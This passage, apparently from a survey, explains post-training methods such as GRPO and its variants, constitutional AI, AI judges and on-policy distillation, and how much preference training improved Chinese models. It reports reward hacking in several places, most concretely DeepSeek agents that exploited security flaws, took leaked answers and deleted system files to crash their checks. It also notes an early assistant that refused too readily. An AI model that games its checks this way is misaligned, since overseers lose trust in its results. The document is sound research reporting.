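| KL penalty | Part of the reward | A separate term in the loss |
| Limit on each update | Clipped probability ratio | The same |

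Most of GRPO is therefore PPO. Even the formula that DeepSeek used to estimate the KL penalty came from Schulman, PPO's lead author. Using other answers as a baseline was not entirely new either. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar method, which computes each sample's baseline from the other samples in its group, to work from 2019. DeepSeek's contribution was to combine such a baseline with PPO's clipped update, divide by the spread of the group's rewards, and show that the result worked on a strong mathematical model.

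The clipping that GRPO inherited from PPO probably had no effect in that first experiment. DeepSeekMath updated the policy only once after each round of sampling, so the policy being updated was still the one that had written the answers. The probability ratio, which clipping keeps close to 1, was therefore already 1.

DeepSeekMath also shows how much of its model's ability came from this step. The model has 7 billion parameters and began as a DeepSeek model trained mainly on code.

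| Stage | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| After 500 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After SFT | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

GRPO accounted for about 5 of the 39 points gained on MATH, while the additional text accounted for almost 24. GRPO used only English questions related to the two tests in the table, but it also raised the score on CMATH, a Chinese test, from 84.6% to 88.8%.

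Shao and colleagues then tested whether the model could solve new problems after GRPO. They had it answer each question many times, before and after training. Its most common answer was right more often after training, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not increase. GRPO seemed to make the model more reliable on questions it could already answer. The researchers thought the lack of new solutions might be due to reusing questions from SFT and sampling answers in a simple way, so the result does not show a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

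In the DeepSeekMath experiments, scoring each step of a solution worked better than scoring only the whole solution. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% old data mixed in, also helped, mostly in the first round.

### Criticisms of the formula

Researchers found several faults in GRPO once many groups were using it. One is that it penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 carries a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a policy may therefore learn to write needlessly long answers when it cannot solve a problem.

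Another criticism is that dividing by the standard deviation distorts how much each question counts. If seven of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is only 0.33, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one gets +0.38. If four are right, every advantage is +1 or −1. Ignoring signs, the eight advantages add up to 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the second. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so the division raises the relative weight of lopsided groups, though they still count less than even ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, concludes that nearly decided questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true of the single odd answer but not of the group as a whole.

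A 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right", removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, this makes training noisier.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, tested such changes one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that the best choice depended on the model and the data. On easy problems, nearly all the answers were soon correct, so the standard deviation was tiny and dividing by it made training unstable. Removing the division helped there but made little difference on hard problems. They got the best results by subtracting the group's average but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Giving every token equal weight, regardless of the length of its answer, helped base models, but GRPO's original averaging usually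 worked better for models that had already been through post-training.

Groups with identical scores waste effort because the policy learns nothing from them. If a policy gets a question right 90% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct about 43% of the time. The waste grows as the policy improves. DAPO, another variant from 2025, discards such groups, much as Zhipu had discarded prompts without contrast before running PPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that all three methods are ways of handling the group's standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO drops the groups where it is zero.

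DAPO also loosens the clip that GRPO took from PPO. With an ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% in a round, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so unlikely tokens become more likely only slowly. Liu and colleagues found that the clip most often limited increases for words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 improved models that had already been through post-training, but did little for base models or even harmed them.

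More recently, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) objected to the group average itself in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They consider only groups that mix correct and incorrect answers, because the others give the policy nothing to learn from. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a correct answer should get an advantage of 0.95, before any division by the standard deviation. But in a group of eight with one correct answer, the average is 12.5%, so that answer gets 0.875, and less if others are correct too. The policy is therefore rewarded too little for rare successes on hard problems and penalized too little for rare mistakes on easy ones. The researchers acknowledge that the average is unbiased across all groups, so "biased" applies only to the mixed ones. Still, giving hard problems more weight improved results on five mathematics tests.

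### PPO and GRPO compared

DeepSeekMath mainly compared GRPO with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers and discards the wrong ones. GRPO did better, even when the rejection-sampling model kept generating fresh answers. But the paper did not compare GRPO with PPO, so it gives little evidence on whether a value model is worth using. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned value models after DeepSeek-R1 because GRPO was simpler and needed less memory, and value models were often unreliable.

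Wei and colleagues, at the American company Scale AI, ran the comparison more than 1,200 times, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same update rule and varied the number of answers used in each update. With few answers, PPO generally did better because its value model reduced the noise. With more answers, the noise in GRPO averaged out, but the errors in PPO's value model remained.

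On mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value model once each update used 1,024 answers. It caught up with the other two versions at 256 and 1,024 answers but did not overtake them. DeepSeekMath's batch size was 1,024, so DeepSeek may have lost little by dropping the value model.

PPO had some help in these tests because its value model was given information that the policy was not, including the correct answer and a worked solution in mathematics. The language models were also small, and their rewards came from checks of correctness, so the results may not apply to training on human preferences. Still, they suggest that neither method is better in every case. The value model was worth its extra computing at small batch sizes, but at larger ones GRPO matched PPO's performance with less computing.

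GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer. On command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, it caught up only at 2,048 attempts per update, the largest batch Wei and colleagues tried, and they could manage only one training run for each setting. Each attempt at such a long task takes a lot of computation, which makes large batches harder to run, and several recent methods have brought the value model back.

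## Replacing human judges with AI judges and checkable answers

PPO and GRPO need a score for every answer, and DPO needs a label showing which of two answers is better, but neither the scores nor the labels have to come from a person. From 2022, developers increasingly used language models to judge answers, and simple programs where a question has a definite answer.

### Anthropic's written principles

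Anthropic's researchers wanted to learn how people could supervise AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, and *Constitutional AI* proposed using AI to help. They also had more immediate reasons. Their first assistant refused too readily, every change to its goals required new comparisons, and nobody could read tens of thousands of comparisons and identify the goal behind them. The researchers therefore wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

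In the first stage of training, a model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt that invited a harmful reply, criticised its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. In one example, the model recommends an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, criticises this as an invasion of privacy, and then advises against it. Anthropic collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of which were machine-written. It then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

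The fine-tuned model next wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model read both answers and one of the principles, then chose the less harmful answer in a multiple-choice format. Its probabilities for options A and B became the training target for the reward model. In the 2017 loss, μ₁ was 1, 0 or one half, depending on the person's choice, but here it could take any value from 0 to 1. If the feedback model gives A 80%, μ₁ is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, more than B.

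Keeping these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. But when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1 anyway. A target of 99% requires a gap of 4.6 points, and policies trained on such targets gave extreme answers. Anthropic therefore kept the targets between 40% and 60%, which requires a gap of at most 0.41 points.

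The remaining steps were ordinary RLHF. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, about 43% of the total, and the helpful model that wrote the revisions had also been trained using human preferences.

Crowd workers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness judgements, at the same level of helpfulness, and the new models were almost never evasive. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because Anthropic told the evaluators to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones but had not told the workers behind the older harmlessness data to do so. Reward hacking still occurred with an AI judge. After too much training, the policy became overly harsh or told most users who sent harmful prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

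### DeepSeek-V3 as its own judge

DeepSeek adopted Anthropic's idea by name. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company chose the source of the reward by the type of question:

- Where a rule can check the answer, as with a numerical result or code that has to pass tests, the rule gives the reward.
- Where a reference answer exists but the wording can vary, a reward model decides whether the two match.
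- Where there is no definite answer, as in creative writing, the reward model scores the response itself.

The reward model started from V3 after SFT. Its training data included each score and the reasoning behind it, which DeepSeek thought made reward hacking less likely. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also had V3 vote several times on its own answers and used the result as feedback, a method it calls "the constitutional AI approach". It reports much better results in subjective evaluations, but it doesn't give the principles or compare the model with a version trained without this feedback.

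V3 was about as good a judge as the best American models of the time. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, it scored 87.0%, compared with 86.7% for the best version of GPT-4o and 88.7% for the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking the majority of six votes raised V3's score to 89.6%. If V3's mistakes had been independent, even three votes would have raised the score to about 95%, so V3 must often make the same mistake each time.

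DeepSeek later built a dedicated judge with 27 billion parameters that writes out an assessment before giving a score. Its average over four tests rose slightly with more votes, from 69.9 with a single judgement to 70.6 with eight votes and 71.0 with 32, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025).

### R1-Zero: rewards without preferences

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any preference data. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT, which they thought could limit a model, and applied reinforcement learning with GRPO directly to the V3 base model. They used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following this format.

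The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in each step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

The answers also became longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and the model more often went back over its work. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000, which Guo and colleagues took as evidence that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped, so some of the change may come from the higher limit.

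Reinforcement learning built this ability on what the V3 base model had already learned from a large amount of worked mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this earlier training let the model produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the successful ones.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for keeping learned reward models out of reasoning tasks. Policies tend to exploit these models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the first version of the R1 paper, describes a related failure in DeepSeek's attempt to reward individual steps of reasoning. It was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

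When only the final answer is checked, a correct answer earns full reward even if the reasoning is wrong. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct.

R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its training had done little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions.

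### How DeepSeek turned R1-Zero into R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, starting again from the V3 base model:

1. SFT on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, V3 used these as models for rewriting more, and people checked the results.
2. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, plus a small reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered programming scores.
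3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were correct solutions sampled from the model after the second stage, and the rest covered subjects such as writing and factual questions.
4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general prompts.

The first stage was partly a product decision. Guo and colleagues wanted the reasoning to use "I" because users found this more engaging. They warn that it may also lead people to trust the model too much, and that the lively style reflects DeepSeek's choices rather than human-like intelligence.

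Learned rewards entered only in the fourth stage, and only for general prompts.

| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bugs to fix | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| General requests | 66,000 | Helpfulness reward model |
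| Safety | 12,000 | Safety reward model |

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared. DeepSeek told V3 to write its own answer first, then judge which of the two was more helpful, relevant and concise, on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times and shuffled the order of the answers, since a judge may favour whichever it reads first. It kept only pairs with a clear average difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. The reward model was built like R1, with an extra layer to produce a score.

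For safety, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The model classified each answer by itself rather than comparing two. It scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, while the helpfulness model scored only the final answer. Safe RLHF, a paper from Peking University, also scored safety and helpfulness separately, but it applied both scores to every answer. In R1's training, each prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, so an answer to a general request could not lose reward for being unsafe.

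The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. It limited their use because, in a longer run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. OpenAI had measured the same kind of over-optimisation on summaries in 2020, with people rather than an AI as judges. For tasks without a reliable reward, Guo and colleagues used human annotation to produce SFT examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

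### Judges that explain themselves

Older reward models give an answer a single number. A generative reward model also writes out its reasoning, so it can examine an answer point by point. Developers often give it a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a judge model scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and some criteria carry more weight than others. If one criterion has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, an answer that fully meets the first and half meets the second earns 3.5 of the 4 available points.

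Specific criteria reduce the influence of a judge's general tastes, but reward hacking remains a risk. *PaperGym* (2026) points out that a policy can still learn to exploit what the judge overlooks.

Zhipu uses several sources of reward. It trained *GLM-5* with SFT first, then with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on long tasks with software tools, and finally on general conversation. In the reasoning stage, a test or a judge model marked each answer as pass or fail. Zhipu chose problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved, but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. The American models' results therefore affected which problems GLM-5 trained on, even where it did not copy their answers.

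For conversation, Zhipu rewards correctness first, then a natural and empathetic manner, then qualities specific to the task. It kept ordinary reward models because their scores are steady and take little compute, although policies exploit them more easily. Generative judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule.

DeepSeek dropped the single-number reward model with V4 in April 2026. It still checks answers with rules and tests where it can. For everything else, according to DeepSeek's technical report on V4, the model being trained acts as a generative judge guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports that this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", whereas conventional RLHF needs a great many.

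Training the judge and the policy together keeps the judge up to date as the policy changes. But a model that has learned a falsehood may both write it and approve it. DeepSeek calls the scoring highly robust but gives no supporting figures and does not explain how it decides whether a judgement was good. The few human annotations may matter a great deal, because they are one of the only checks from outside the model.

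### On-policy distillation

Training one model on many kinds of task can make it worse at some of them. Chinese labs have recently dealt with this by training several models and then combining their skills in one through on-policy distillation. In ordinary imitation, a student model trains on text generated by its teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. This lets the student learn what to do after its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's solutions.

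DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, each with SFT and then GRPO. This followed the pipeline for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), but on-policy distillation replaced that model's final round of mixed reinforcement learning. More than ten specialists taught the final model, which was trained to reduce

loss = Σ wᵢ KL(π, πᵢ)

Here π is the student, πᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives that specialist. For a single token, KL(π, πᵢ) is the sum of π(v) ln[π(v)/πᵢ(v)] over every possible token v. Suppose the student gives "so" and "but" 50% each, while the specialist gives them 90% and 10%. KL(π, πᵢ) is then about 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the specialist's.

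RLHF uses the same KL measure to stop a policy from drifting, and there is a closer connection between the two methods. Suppose the teacher were the exact best policy for an RLHF problem, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x), as in the derivation of DPO. Then

KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π_ref) − E[r(x, y)]/β + E[ln Z(x)]

Multiplying by −β gives the RLHF objective, E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref), minus a term the student cannot affect. Moving towards this teacher is therefore the same problem as maximizing the teacher's reward under a KL penalty. Real teachers only approximate π*, but the student can still acquire preferences that a teacher learned from a reward model, even if the student never uses that reward model itself.

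Zhipu uses the method to undo forgetting. In *GLM-5*, copies of the model saved at the end of earlier stages become the teachers in a last round of training. The software takes the GRPO formula and replaces the advantage of each token with

A = ln[π_teacher(token) / π(token)]

A token gets an advantage of 1.10 if the teacher assigns it three times the probability that the student does, and −1.10 if the teacher assigns it a third of the student's probability. The student needs to write only one answer to each prompt because there is no group average to calculate. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as a memory of an earlier stage of training. DeepSeek found that scoring only the tokens the student wrote made training noisy and often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than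 100,000 tokens.

Alibaba had already used on-policy distillation to save money. Its largest Qwen3 models went through four stages: SFT on long worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT to combine reasoning with quick replies, and general reinforcement learning. Smaller models learned from the large ones instead, which according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) took a tenth of the computing time and gave better results. According to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the student first trains on the teacher's answers to acquire basic reasoning, and then on its own answers with the teacher's probabilities as a guide.

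Later Qwen models that handle images or sound kept much of this design. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists SFT, distillation from a stronger model, and then separate reinforcement learning for reasoning and for general tasks. For Qwen3-Omni's general tasks, Qwen3 acted as the judge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also got better results from small models by training them on R1's answers than by training them directly with reinforcement learning.

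### Building tasks that a program can check

By September 2026, DeepSeek was putting most of its effort into training tasks. In its V4.1-Flash report, the company says it used no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all the post-training gains to more, better and more varied training data and environments. This is DeepSeek's own assessment, but it has little reason to play down its inventions.

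Each task consists of a problem, an environment and a way to check the result. DeepSeek trained the model to build such tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and free of serious flaws. For programming, one AI agent picks a starting point in a real project and decides what to test. Another sets up the software and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat before the task is used in training.

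DeepSeek collects failures and complaints from employees who use the model, rebuilds the situations in which they occurred, and trains the model on them. DeepSeek learns from a complaint that an answer was bad, as it would from a comparison, but it can also reproduce the situation as many times as it likes.

Checks by a program proved less secure than DeepSeek had suggested in its V3 report, which described rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". By V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek was frequently seeing agents attempt reward hacking. Some exploited recently discovered security flaws or obtained leaked answers from servers that supply software packages. Others deleted system files and crashed the environment. DeepSeek responded with tighter restrictions on files and network access, and it now counts a crash as a failed attempt. Even if the arithmetic that checks an answer is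 sound, an agent with access to a computer can sometimes get at the answer or the checker without solving the problem.

### How much of the 2017 method remains?

R1-Zero is the best argument for treating these models as a separate line of research from RLHF. Christiano and colleagues hid the score in Atari games to find out whether a policy could learn without it, whereas R1-Zero was trained on a score for correct answers. Go programs similarly learn from wins and losses, and programmers have always tested code by running it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Mellum 2 was trained with checkable rewards instead of RLHF because a program could check every training problem, so there was no need for a reward model whose errors might mislead the policy.

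DeepSeek also tried to borrow more directly from game-playing programs. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, it tried using a value model to guide a search through possible solutions, much as DeepMind's Go programs search through possible moves, but gave up because the value model was too hard to train. The simpler part of the approach, rewarding the right result, did work.

The use of a KL penalty is weak evidence that these reasoning models continue earlier RLHF work. OpenAI's researchers used the penalty in 2019 to keep the policy close to text that people had judged. In R1-Zero, its weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move any distance from the base model, as long as it moved gradually. Zhipu removed the penalty from GLM-5's reasoning stage to speed up improvement.

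The case for continuity is stronger for ordinary conversation. R1's helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers and then supplied the reward for training the policy, as in 2017. V3 replaced the annotators, but the rest was the same, and the policy still tended to exploit the reward model. V4 has no separate reward model, but its judge learns alongside the policy, as the 2017 predictor did. In their background on post-training, DeepSeek's Guo and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues for RLHF and Ouyang and colleagues for the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

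R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason without human preferences, but DeepSeek did not develop it independently of RLHF. Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, also introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. DeepSeek had first used GRPO with learned reward models. Replacing the learned model with a rule changed the source of the score but left the training loop much as it was.

Training with preference rewards took up a small share of R1's computing time. R1-Zero and R1 together used 147,000 chip-hours, of which 41,000 went to R1's own training. Even if the fourth stage used all 41,000 and every step took the same computing time, the 400 steps with preference rewards would account for less than 10,000 hours, or about 7% of the total. But most prompts from ordinary users are not competition problems, and for those prompts, only these steps used reinforcement learning to reward the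 quality of an answer rather than its correctness or format.

Human judgement still shapes all of these assistants. People wrote Anthropic's principles and the instructions that defined a helpful answer for V3. Annotators checked the answers to general questions in V3's SFT data, and DeepSeek reused some of that data for R1. Zhipu has experts write answers for GLM-5 to learn from. People now spend less time choosing between two answers and more time writing the criteria and examples that a model uses to choose.

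## How much preference training improved the models

To measure what preference training added to a model, one needs its results from just before and just after that stage. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published such comparisons, but they measured different things. "Capability" can mean knowledge and reasoning, following instructions, or writing answers that people prefer, and training can improve one without the others. For example, a model asked for a dumpling recipe in under 100 words may know the recipe but ignore the limit, or keep to the limit but write poorly.

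### ChatGLM before and after

Hou and colleagues had people compare Zhipu's 32-billion-parameter model after PPO with the SFT model it started from. They used 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight areas, and two evaluators judged each pair of responses. The researchers made it easy to call a tie so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

| Area | PPO model won | Tie | SFT model won |
|---|---|---|---|
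| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Role play | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Extracting meaning from text | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Multilingual tasks | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% |
| Overall | 30% | 55% | 15% |

The PPO model won on 30% of the instructions and the SFT model on 15%, which is the source of the "15% more wins" in the paper's abstract. On more than half the instructions, the evaluators saw no clear difference. Excluding ties, the PPO model won about two thirds of the time. InstructGPT beat its own SFT version 73% of the time, but that comparison used different prompts and rules, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

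The overall percentages work out to about 119 wins to 59, which is too lopsided to be luck. The results for individual areas are less certain. In mathematics, 16% and 14% of 50 instructions are 8 wins and 7. The gain in programming is larger, at 11 wins to 3, but it is weak evidence of improvement at writing programs, because most of these instructions asked for practical guidance, such as how to install a software package on Linux.

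Zhipu also tested its models on AlignBench, where GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it out of 10. The test has 683 questions in eight categories. Mathematics and logic make up half of the overall score, and the other six categories, from professional knowledge to role play, make up the rest. The same table includes DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model with and without DPO.

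| Model | Method | Overall score before | Overall score after | Change in mathematics and logic | Change in the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | PPO | 4.58 | 4.90 | +0.37 | +0.27 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | DPO | 4.58 | 4.80 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| ChatGLM-32B | PPO | 6.37 | 6.75 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| ChatGLM-32B | DPO | 6.37 | 6.68 | +0.22 | +0.41 |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | DPO | 6.43 | 6.69 | +0.02 | +0.49 |

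All five scores rose, by 0.22 to 0.38 points. After SFT alone, the larger ChatGLM model scored 1.79 points higher than the smaller one, which is a fifth of its size, so PPO raised scores by about a fifth as much as the increase in size did. PPO also closed about a third of the gap between the larger model and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 7.53.

Hou and colleagues conclude that human preferences have more to do with style and format than with deep thinking, and that their reward model suits creative writing better than mathematics or logic. DeepSeek's results fit this conclusion well, but Zhipu's own fit it less well. PPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's logic score by 0.60 and its writing score by only 0.47, although human evaluators had seen hardly any improvement in logic. The smaller model gained most in professional knowledge (1.13) and mathematics (0.86), and got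 slightly worse at role play. Some of these changes are probably noise, because each category had an average of only 85 questions.

GPT-4's preference for longer answers may explain part of the larger model's gain, but not the smaller model's gain from PPO, which made its answers shorter.

As in OpenAI's tests, only the models with preference training benefited from the extra work annotators put into comparing answers. Zhipu did not test how much the models would have improved if annotators had spent the same hours on example answers.

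### Qwen-14B and the weights Alibaba released

Bai and colleagues at Alibaba wrote 300 Chinese instructions on subjects including general knowledge, creative writing, programming and mathematics. For each one, three annotators ranked answers from five models: Qwen-7B after SFT, Qwen-14B after SFT, Qwen-14B after RLHF, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers charted how often each of the other four models won, tied or lost against GPT-3.5. They report that the RLHF model beat both SFT models "by significant margins" but did worse than GPT-4.

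This test isolates the effect of preference training better than most, because the two 14-billion-parameter models differ only in the preference stage. But it compares them indirectly, by measuring each against GPT-3.5. A model can improve its record against GPT-3.5 by winning on prompts where the SFT model narrowly lost, while doing no better elsewhere. The annotators ranked the two Qwen models' answers together, so the models could also have been compared directly.

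The Qwen team's own introduction to the series, published four months after the first release, similarly describes the RLHF model as more creative and better at following instructions. It says annotators preferred the model's answers, but gives no figures. It also calls it a consensus that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning data is enough to make a chat model, and says PPO is hard to train.

Alibaba probably did not release the RLHF model's weights in 2023. A copy of the Qwen project page on GitHub, with news up to 30 November 2023, describes chat models aligned through "SFT and RLHF (not released yet)". The note in parentheses is slightly ambiguous, but it presumably refers to RLHF, because Alibaba had already released chat models in four sizes. Alibaba first released Qwen chat weights with preference training in the next generation, Qwen1.5.

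The test scores also suggest that the main table of chat results in Bai and colleagues' technical report describes SFT models, even though the report's abstract emphasizes the ones trained with RLHF. On the project page, the released Qwen-14B-Chat scores 64.6 on MMLU, 69.8 on C-Eval, 60.1 on GSM8K and 43.9 on HumanEval. The report gives exactly the same scores for Qwen-14B-Chat without examples in the prompt, and the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model match as well.

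In 2023 many developers outside Alibaba formed their opinion of Qwen from a model that had never been trained against a reward model, and it compared well with open models of its size. Customers of Alibaba's paid service may have used a different model. The project page says the service ran in-house versions but gives no details.

### What the base models could already do

Bai and colleagues also published scores for base models and chat models on the same tests, including models from other companies. In the table below, the first number is the base model's score and the second is the chat model's. The prompts for both models contained the same number of worked examples, with none on HumanEval.

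| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 58.2 → 57.0 | 63.5 → 59.3 | 51.7 → 54.1 | 29.9 → 37.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.3 → 66.5 | 72.1 → 71.7 | 61.3 → 59.3 | 32.3 → 43.9 |
| Baichuan 2-13B | 59.5 → 57.3 | 59.0 → 56.7 | 52.8 → 55.3 | 17.1 → 17.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.8 → 63.8 | 50.1 → 44.3 | 63.3 → 59.3 | 29.9 → 32.3 |

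On the two knowledge tests, seven of the eight scores fell after post-training, and the eighth rose by 0.2. Training on text prediction had a much larger effect. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gets 25%, and Qwen-14B's base model scored about 41 points above that before post-training. It also scored 8 points more than the 7-billion-parameter base model, which was trained on less text.

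Programming is the exception, with scores rising for all four models. Qwen-72B's rose from 35.4 to 64.6, according to the project page. If the Qwen chat weights were SFT models, training on example answers produced these gains without any preference training. The models may have learned some of this ability from new examples of code, and the base models may already have had some of it but not reliably written complete functions when asked.

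Baichuan 2 and Llama 2 did have preference training, but it had no visible benefit on these tests. Each pair of scores reflects all of post-training, so preference training could have caused a loss, repaired one or done neither. The researchers also collected other companies' scores from several places and used the best available, so differences of a point or two are unreliable.

Tests with worked examples understate how much post-training helps ordinary users, because the examples show a base model what kind of answer to give, and people typing questions into a chatbot don't provide any. Qwen-14B-Chat scored 64.6 on MMLU without examples, only two points less than with five. Bai and colleagues doubted that traditional tests could measure chat models properly and wanted new ones.

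### The last stage of DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* has the most detailed figures, because DeepSeek tested the model after each of its four training stages. The first column shows R1-Zero, a separate model trained only on checkable problems, so the difference between the first two columns does not show the effect of a training stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | 1. SFT on thousands of examples | 2. Checkable rewards | 3. SFT on 800,000 examples | 4. Mixed rewards (final R1) |
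|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
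| IF-Eval (obeying explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred by a model judge) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred by a model judge) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the ArenaHard score by 16.7. Scores on MMLU and GPQA hardly changed. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so its gain of 1.7 points equals about half a problem. DeepSeek's researchers describe the improvements in mathematics and code as marginal, which is fair for mathematics but not for Codeforces, where the rating rose by 283 points.

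Preference training may not account for the whole jump on the two preference tests. The last stage used checkable rewards throughout its 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added the preference rewards, along with general prompts, only for the final 400. The table has no scores from step 1,300, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each kind of reward.

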